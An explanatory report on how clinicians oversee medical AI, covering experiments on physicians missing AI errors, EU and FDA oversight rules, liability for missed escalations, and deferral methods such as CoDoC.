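In the Qazi trial, the physician made the diagnosis with optional advice from the AI. The simulation that Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 is closer to how hospitals practise general review, where the AI writes and the doctor approves. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit the replies before "sending" them.

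Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts with errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error in the AI-drafted patient messages. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the errors. Five noticed the problem in the child's case, and one corrected all four drafts.

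Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't tell how often its doctors catch errors in AI drafts just by tracking how often they edit them.

Nine in ten of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and three in four thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant about the four flawed ones.

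### What the catch rates do to the comparison

Targeted intervention leaves fewer errors than general review when *s* × *c* > *g*, where *s* is the trigger's sensitivity, *c* is the catch rate on flagged cases, and *g* is the catch rate under general review. The worked example assumed that *c* was 90% and *g* was 60%, so *s* had to exceed about 67%. In the Biro simulation, *g* was 33%, which would lower the required sensitivity to about 37% if *c* stayed at 90%. The Qazi trial's results would leave the required sensitivity roughly the same as in the worked example.

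An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found even lower catch rates for some readers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

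| | Share of AI output that was wrong | Catch rate *g* | Trigger sensitivity needed if *c* is 90% | Needed if *c* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro simulation | 22% | 33% | 37% | 56% |
| Qazi trial, altered advice | 50% | 54–62% | 60–69% | 90% or more; at the top of the range, no trigger suffices |
| Dratsch mammograms | 24% | 20–46% | 22–51% | 33–76% |

The last column is there because none of these experiments measured *c*. Physicians missed many errors even when errors were common. In the Biro simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and physicians missed two thirds of the faulty ones. In the Qazi trial, half of the altered set was wrong, and the catch rate was far below 90%. These results weaken one reason to expect a high *c*, which was that errors are more common among flagged cases, at 14% in the worked example.

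Giving clinicians a set of cases with more errors in it is evidently not enough to make them catch a high share of those errors. If they do catch 90% of errors in flagged cases, it must be because they have more time for each case or because the flag makes them suspicious. The experiments therefore make general review look worse than the worked example assumed, but they also cast doubt on the 90% figure that made targeted intervention look good.

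### How far these errors resemble real ones

AI errors are probably rarer in practice than in these experiments. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot of an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinic note. Physicians rated 356 of its notes and found significant errors in 5.3% of them. A small number carried a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected them. The true error rate may be higher, since the raters may have overlooked some errors, but it is probably still far below the rates in the experiments. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers when cancers were rare, so doctors at work may likewise catch a smaller share of AI errors than the doctors in the experiments did.

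It is harder to say whether the errors were unusually easy to see. The Qazi study used errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify, but doctors may not be able to identify the mistakes a language model makes on its own. The errors in the Biro simulation's four faulty drafts ranged from a typo to a missed emergency, yet physicians overlooked each at a similar rate. Obviousness may matter less than expected, or 20 physicians may be too few to show a difference. When 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 41% to 85%.

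Mistakes in either experiment could not harm a patient, which may have made some physicians careless. But people who know that researchers will mark their answers may also take more care than they would at the end of a long clinic. Doctors answering real messages may also know the patient and remember something that contradicts the draft. The experiments cannot establish which of these effects is largest.

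### Does judging first help?

Defenders of general review can reply that these doctors checked badly because the checking was poorly designed. Training alone is unlikely to fix the problem, since every physician in the Qazi trial had 20 hours of it, though the training may still have helped, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A more promising idea is to make doctors commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

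In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also had physicians answer before seeing the AI's response, but used the AI's own errors instead of planting them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a language model system that cites medical sources. They judged whether the citations supported the response and could then change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

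The results were different when CORA was wrong, which the paper's counts imply happened in 92 of 736 decisions. These errors were real, and every physician had committed to an answer first. In 48 of the 92 decisions, the physician had started with the correct answer, and 31 kept it. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none found the correct one afterwards. Physicians therefore caught 31 of the 92 errors, or 34%, almost the same rate as in the Biro simulation.

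Physicians who had begun with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Making their own judgment first may protect doctors well enough against errors that look weak, but they most need protection against errors that come with a plausible reference.

Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared judging first with seeing the AI's answer first, in a trial of 70 American physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. This is not very surprising, because the AI alone scored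 slightly higher than either group, so following it usually helped. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

The experiment also exposed a drawback of having physicians judge first. They pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis tended to match them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor. Judging first also took about 15% longer per case in an analysis that excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

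### Does it help to mark the doubtful parts?

The evidence for warning doctors about particular outputs is somewhat better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived the rating from the average of three language models from different families. The group that saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the group that did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

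Flawed advice had lowered performance by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the warnings may have recovered about half of the loss, although the two trials used different models. The traffic light works much like a trigger, except that the doctor still has to look at everything. Its task may have been unusually easy, because the researchers put the errors in on purpose and there was no reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues' citations suggest that the green light could be persuasive.

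*CARE* (2026) addresses omissions, which are hard to spot because there is nothing on the page to question. Its software marks sentences in the source document that an AI-written medical summary may have wrongly left out. In a small test, reviewers identified 50.4% of the omissions unaided and 79.0% with the software.

The apparent improvement is large partly because the second figure counts an omission as identified whenever the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing. Clinicians found another 22.3% of the omissions beyond those the software had flagged, and they independently highlighted 52.2% of its flags. If they highlighted true and false flags equally often, they marked about 52% of all omissions themselves, hardly more than they did unaided. In the condition's terms, the software may have had a decent *s* while *c* stayed near a half. The test also had only three clinicians,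 all co-authors of the paper.

### Time, effort and experience

The evidence that lighter workloads help doctors catch an AI's errors is less clear than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They did half of the images under time pressure.

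Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI's number. More time might therefore make such mistakes smaller but not rarer. The 7% is not a miss rate comparable to the Biro simulation's 67%, because it leaves out every case in which the expert was wrong from the start.

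In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. The participants were not doctors, but a doctor who can approve a draft with one click and needs several minutes to rewrite it faces the same temptation. Rewriting also reduces the time that the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem that used 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

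Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn to distrust a faulty AI by using it. Each of 105 doctors recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were uninformative, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

The doctors saw each outcome right after making their choice, and they could have withheld the drug from some patients in each group to compare the results. Most kept trusting the labels anyway. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too. The fictitious patients came with no medical history, so the doctors had little information besides the label. But doctors in a real clinic seldom learn right away what happened to each patient, so they have even less chance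 of discovering that the software is wrong.

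## What the law asks of a supervising clinician

The doctors in these experiments were free to overrule the AI, but they still failed to correct many of its errors. European and American rules on human oversight mainly address whether a clinician can understand and overrule the software, and largely leave open how often the clinician must check its output.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and set strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can avoid this classification.

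Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The developer can build the measures into the software, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

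Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

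Clause (b) is probably the weakest of these protections. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had 20 hours of training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

None of this obliges a clinician to approve every output of a medical AI. The omission seems deliberate, because the legislators did include a confirmation requirement in paragraph 5, for remote biometric identification such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under that paragraph, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

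Clause (d), by contrast, supports reviewing individual outputs, because nobody can override an output that nobody sees. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, examine this problem using software that reads prostate MRI scans. When the software rules out significant cancer with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. Shojaei and colleagues call the oversight requirement potentially ambiguous, since it could mean verifying outputs or making sure the whole system works properly.

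They prefer to send only uncertain cases to a radiologist, provided the software has been shown to rule out cancer about as well as experts do. Staff could still refer a scan the software had cleared, for instance because the image was poor, and radiologists would check a random sample of cleared scans. Having an expert read everything would defeat the purpose of the software, which is to save radiologists' time. They cite a study that put the saving at 12.5% of the workload.

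Article 14 is built on proportionality, so the better reading seems to be that it permits targeted intervention, as long as the arrangement suits the risk and someone can step in. But the analysis by Shojaei and colleagues is a legal argument without performance data, and no regulator has yet had to apply Article 14 to a medical device.

### When Article 14 takes effect

The original Act would have applied these duties to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027. According to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide*, one reason for the delay that followed was that the first technical standard manufacturers needed reached public consultation eight months late.

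The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Most medical devices get the later date. Some may count as stand-alone systems and face the earlier one, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary of the European Parliament's amendments.

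Industry associations wanted the high-risk requirements to apply to medical devices only through device law. The final compromise did not adopt this, so manufacturers will have to satisfy both sets of rules from 2028. Until then, Europe has no general duty of human oversight for AI medical devices. Shojaei and colleagues find only that existing device law requires safety mechanisms, a requirement that might imply an override.

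European patients can demand human intervention when software makes a decision about them from their health data without human involvement, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an analysis of the EU's data protection law. In this reading, the patient's demand triggers a review at the final stage, where a human can confirm or change the decision.

### The FDA's test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches the clinician's role by asking which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the agency interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it reissued on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

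1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

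For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its inputs, how it reaches recommendations and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show what is missing or unusual in the patient's data.

Software for urgent decisions fails the test however well the developer explains it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. One of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. It does not meet the third criterion because it gives one specific output instead of a list of options, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The agency does not extend this exception to a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide immediate escalation. According to Covington's *5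 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias, citing only a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The conclusion is plausible, but the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports it. Time pressure made the experts' AI-induced mistakes larger but not more frequent.

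Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before it goes on sale. The guidance therefore does not rule out targeted intervention, but software that acts alone and calls a clinician only for selected cases will seldom qualify for the exemption. A trigger designed to summon a doctor urgently will not qualify, nor will software that advises patients directly, as AMIE does.

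The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and developers don't have to show that clinicians catch its errors. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians could inspect CORA's sources but still abandoned most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

| | Article 14 | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What brings in the clinician | Left open; must suit the risk, autonomy and context | Every recommendation, which the clinician must be able to review |
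| What the clinician receives | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | Purpose, inputs, method, validation results and gaps in the patient's data |
| Who answers | People whom the hospital assigns to oversight | The health professional using the software |
| How fast | No limit | No limit, but urgent uses lose the exemption |
| If nobody answers | Not covered; the safe stop needs someone to trigger it | Not covered |

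Neither text specifies a trigger for intervention, whereas recent laws on chatbots and self-harm do. A hospital could comply with either text and still have no plan for when a call to a clinician goes unanswered.

### The case against relying on the clinician

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed the four conditions for meaningful oversight (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene). In Article 14, clauses (a) and (c) concern knowledge, clause (d) concerns authority and clause (e) concerns the ability to intervene, but no clause mentions time. A hospital that gave its doctors ten seconds per output might claim to meet all five clauses, though a regulator could reply that such oversight fails paragraph 1's requirement to be "effective".

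Time is the hardest condition for general review to meet. At one minute each, reviewing all 10,000 outputs in the worked example would take 167 hours, while reviewing only the 575 flagged ones would take less than ten. For targeted intervention, the difficult condition is the ability to intervene, because a clinician cannot act on a case that the trigger doesn't flag. According to Duke Health, the three want hospitals to plan for all four conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

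Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the clinician in the loop a flawed solution, mainly because, they argue, it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This reading goes beyond Article 14, which requires only that oversight be possible and proportionate, and beyond the FDA's guidance, which describes the conditions for an exemption. But hospitals that share it may adopt general review even where the law doesn't require it.

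*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., *The Lancet*, 2026) argues that such oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. It cites the constraints on clinicians' time and harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, which a single, supposedly neutral reviewer may not notice. A trigger for clinician intervention would also need to be designed to account for these harms.

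Nicholson Price accepts that clinicians will stay in the loop for a long time and wants hospitals to specify what those clinicians are there to do. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes explaining results kindly to a patient from checking that the results are accurate. Someone who is good at explaining results may have neither the time nor the training to check them. Price also thinks that constant supervision defeats one purpose of medical AI. A tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work doesn't help a town without an ophthalmologist if one has to check each answer.

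The Regulatory Review reports that, for the longer term, Price wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight and approve those that are safe under those conditions. Experts would then audit random samples. This resembles targeted intervention, except that the safety case would rest mainly on the software's own performance.

Other proposals change who calls in the clinician. *How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that human experts review an AI's decisions only on appeal, as higher courts do. This is a weakness in medicine because patients have to suspect an error before they can appeal, and a patient whose scan the software wrongly reports as clear has little reason to suspect one.

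In *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, Roy (2026) proposes that the software call in a human when its own checks find a problem. It would check its uncertainty, then whether its output makes sense in context, then whether it is drifting from its ethical aims. A fourth layer would keep humans in command. Roy sets out the architecture and the mathematics but has not tested them on clinical cases. The uncertainty check may be unreliable, because AMIE's confidence rose during conversations whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis.

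Experts made a more radical argument in August 2026. According to Medical Economics, they expect AI to deliver better care within a few years than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI, and they think supervising physicians may make things worse. epocrates adds that they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. AMIE's results fit this argument, since overseers lowered the rated quality of 13 of its 60 diagnoses. The models compared with physicians were largely outdated by the time of the report, so current ones may be further ahead. Even so, an AI that does better on average can do worse on some identifiable kinds of case, and a trigger could still send those to a doctor.

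### The case for general review

General review is still useful despite its low catch rates, because it offers some protection against failures that nobody has foreseen. Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A trigger could miss this kind of failure, since its designer has to guess what might go wrong, and a model that relies on the wrong features may still assign high confidence to its answers.

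Random audits, the usual reply, are slow to find rare faults. Suppose an update introduces a fault that spoils ten of a month's 10,000 outputs and never sets off the trigger. A random audit of 5% of outputs has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Under general review, at the 33% catch rate in the Biro simulation, the chance that someone corrects at least one is 98% (1 − 0.67¹⁰). Even with perfect auditors, an audit would have to cover a third of all outputs to match that.

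This is an advantage, though it assumes that clinicians catch the new fault as often as the planted ones. It also depends on someone collecting the corrections, because a doctor who fixes one odd draft cannot know that nine others exist. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, writes that AI errors often go unnoticed, and that even an obvious injury to a patient is not always reported to the FDA.

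General review also makes a human answerable for every output. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* holds that patients should be able to find out who is answerable for an important decision made with AI, ask a human to reconsider it, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. General review makes it easy for patients to do at least the first of these.

A signature doesn't show that the review was any good, as *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes how a clinician can remain fully responsible for a text without being able to verify it. Accountability is a good reason to name someone in charge of each AI system, perhaps the person who sets the trigger's threshold.

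The public may also refuse AI that works without a visible doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of physicians surveyed by the physician network Sermo wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

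But people can want oversight without wanting a doctor to approve every output. Members of the public interviewed for *Cautious optimism* thought the amount of oversight should depend on the risk. One wanted a human always involved in critical fields such as health care, while another thought some individual decisions could be made without one. Trust is also fragile if it depends on people overestimating how many errors doctors catch.

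### Who is liable when a trigger fails to fire

Under general review, a clinician approved the harmful output, and that approval is the obvious starting point for a lawsuit. If a system under targeted intervention fails to escalate a case, there may be no clinician who saw it. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* identifies this kind of oversight, in which experts take over only complex or "edge" cases, as a particular safety challenge for autonomous systems such as the chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah.

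American law has not settled what a supervising clinician must do. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that physicians, health systems and manufacturers all face possible claims. A legal analysis reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology describes the signals from case law as "somewhat faint". Its advice covers only AI with a human in the loop, because fully autonomous systems raise further issues, so it offers little help with cases that no human saw.

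Each party should be liable for what it controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for defining a system's use and documenting its limits, hospitals for testing and monitoring it locally, and clinicians for interpreting its output in light of the patient's condition. Suppose the prostate software wrongly clears a patient who has cancer. If its confidence scores were unreliable from the start, the developer should be liable. If the hospital had loosened the threshold to give its radiologists fewer scans to read, or had not noticed that a new scanner was degrading the results, the hospital should be liable. A urologist who never received the scan but ignored worrying symptoms because the software had cleared the patient could still be at fault. Courts may divide the blame differently.

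Who is liable also affects how hospitals set the triggers for escalating a case to a clinician. Clinicians who are liable for cases they never saw will press for cautious thresholds and accept many needless escalations. Developers and hospitals have a reason to find out how many cases should have been escalated but weren't if they are the ones liable.

European law is clearer about reporting missed cases than about compensation for them. If a hospital finds several missed cancers among cleared scans, Shojaei and colleagues advise it to treat them as a suspected serious incident and tell the manufacturer and the authorities immediately. The manufacturer must then report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration within 10 days, and most other serious incidents within 15 days.

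Any later claim will depend on records of the software's confidence, the model version and who approved the threshold. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep their logs for at least six months, but a missed prostate cancer may not be discovered for years.

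## CoDoC and learning to defer

Article 14 and the FDA's guidance leave hospitals to decide which cases a clinician should see. Software can make this decision for each case, given estimates of how often the AI and the clinician are right and how much harm their mistakes cause. Computer scientists call the study of rules for making this decision learning to defer. CoDoC, which Google researchers presented in 2022, applied a simple rule of this kind to mammograms and chest X-rays.

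### The cost rule for one case

The AI should defer when its expected loss exceeds the clinician's expected loss plus the cost of the review. Expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 2, and a clinician is right 90% of the time. Losses can be measured in money or any other unit that puts harm to patients and clinicians' time on one scale. The average loss from deferring is then 12, with 10 from the clinician's errors and 2 from the review. If the AI has a probability *p* of being right, the average loss from keeping the case is 100 × (1 − *p*). This is more than 12 whenever *p* is below 88%, so the AI should defer those cases.

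In general, write *h* for the clinician's chance of being right, *k* for the cost of a review and *L* for the cost of an error. The AI should defer when

*p* < *h* − *k*/*L*.

A case stays with the AI if the AI has an 89% chance of being right, even though the clinician would do slightly better, because the improvement is too small to justify a review. If only one specialist is on duty and a review carries a penalty of 20, the threshold for leaving a case with the AI falls to 70%.

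For this calculation, *h* has to describe the case at hand, so the clinician's average accuracy is not enough. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays. The radiologists' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the algorithms, but they beat all eight on a large subset of the images. Deferral can improve accuracy only if such subsets exist and the software can recognise them.

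When some errors are worse than others, the cases the AI should defer aren't always the ones it is least sure about. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm counts as a loss of 10, and the clinician is wrong about 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the AI puts the chance of disease at 5%, it will call the patient healthy and be right 95% of the time, with an expected loss of 5. The clinician's expected loss is about 1.5, or 3.5 when the review itself is counted as a loss of 2, so the AI should defer. At a 50% chance of disease, the AI should call the patient sick, because its expected loss is 5 and deferring would raise that to 7.5. With these losses, the AI should defer whenever it puts the chance of disease between about 3% and 37%, so a hospital that sent clinicians the cases nearest to 50% would be sending many of the wrong ones.

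In *MPD²-Router*, Zhan (2026) built costs of this kind into software that can send eye images to one of 12 glaucoma experts. A missed case of glaucoma counts as worse than a false alarm, and each expert's time has a cost. On average, the software deferred 48% of test cases. When Zhan trained it on clinical harm alone, it deferred 96%, which is close to general review, and accuracy fell slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%. Removing only the cost of the experts' time raised deferral to 52%, so that cost was only part of the reason the software had deferred fewer cases.

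### How CoDoC finds its bands

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a small program that a hospital can add to a diagnostic AI it already has. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for products that hospitals cannot modify, either because of regulation or because the manufacturer keeps the workings private. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

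Training CoDoC takes three pieces of information about each past case: the AI's score, from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is); the clinician's opinion; and whether disease was present, as established by a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). CoDoC never needs the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough.

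The diagnostic AI already has a cut-off score above which it reports disease. CoDoC estimates what would change if a clinician decided instead. Below the cut-off, the clinician would find some cancers that the AI misses but would also raise some false alarms. Above it, the clinician would clear some healthy patients whom the AI flags but would also miss some real cancers. CoDoC compares the gains with the losses, weighted by how much the hospital values finding disease over avoiding false alarms.

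The result is an "advantage function", which is positive at scores where clinicians do better than the AI. CoDoC defers to clinicians at those scores, which usually form a band in the middle, so it usually accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high.

Cancers are rare, so a hospital may have few examples at any given score. Looking for the band that worked best on past cases can produce many equally good candidates, with no way to choose among them. CoDoC smooths the data by combining information from nearby scores, which produces a single band. The smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of past cases, but it improved results when there were fewer than 1,000.

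### What CoDoC achieved on old scans

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women who attended two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two readers assess each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC used either the AI's answer or the decision the readers had reached at the time.

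| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, tuned to find cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

When tuned to avoid false alarms, CoDoC would have lowered recalls for more tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the percentages in the table work out to about 20%.

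The other setting found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues class its specificity as no worse than double reading's because they allow a margin of five percentage points. That margin is far too generous for screening, because a drop of five points would mean about 50 extra recalls per 1,000 women, which would double the existing recall rate.

On an American dataset with a different manufacturer's AI, CoDoC halved the number of human reads. It cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for radiologists, and found the same share of cancers. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered that share by about three percentage points.

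The tuberculosis results are more informative because CoDoC did not always help. They come from 23,954 people who had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide from the X-ray who needed the laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues added CoDoC to five commercial AI systems. With three of them, it raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but a human had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. It did not improve the performance of the two strongest systems.

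To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands and gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves. Even then, it hardly improved on the two strongest systems. Radiologists may still have been better on some patients, but the AI's score did not identify those patients. A hospital using either system would have needed a different kind of trigger for deferral, or no routine deferral at all. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying anyone to review cases.

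All these results come from simulations on historical data. The simulations assume that clinicians would read deferred scans as they read them in the ordinary queue, which may not be true. They also count only the disease the AI was built to detect. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may notice another condition, but nobody would notice it on X-rays that the AI read alone.

### Training the rule for the whole system

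An older tradition in computer science, going back to the 1950s, lets a program decline to answer when it is unsure, whoever deals with the case next. Learning to defer also takes account of how good that person is. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, define the loss of the whole system as the AI's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the cases it defers. If *d* is 1 when the software defers a case and 0 when it keeps it, training tries to minimise the average of

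(1 − *d*) × AI's loss + *d* × clinician's loss.

If the clinician's loss includes the cost of review, minimising the loss for each case gives the cost rule again. Mozannar and colleagues also allow a cap on the share of cases deferred, for hospitals with a fixed number of clinicians.

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. Learning to defer can train the AI and the deferral rule together, so that the AI focuses on cases where clinicians are less accurate. Mozannar and Sontag tested this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), using chest X-rays and a simulated expert. In most versions, the expert was more accurate when the X-ray showed a support device, on the assumption that these patients probably have a medical history the expert knows about. An AI trained with this expert can do badly on those X-rays and use its capacity on the rest.

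Joint training is hard, however. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect pair of linear rules exists, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find a pair appreciably better than guessing, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Practical systems therefore rely on approximations. They also need past cases with both a clinician's independent decision and the true answer. These are expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate the clinicians' decisions.

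The experiments with flawed AI advice suggest one clear advantage of deferral, since a clinician who receives a case without the AI's answer cannot be misled by it. Mozannar and colleagues cite over-reliance on AI second opinions as a reason to divide the work this way.

### Deferring with or without the AI's advice

Withholding the AI's answer from a clinician can also withhold useful help. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (September 2026), Sun, Strong and Noble therefore give the software three options: answer alone, defer to a clinician, or defer and show the clinician the AI's output. They used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single composite reader. They then trained rules to choose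 among the three options for each of 14 possible findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart.

| | Accuracy across findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who always saw the AI's output | 92.3% |
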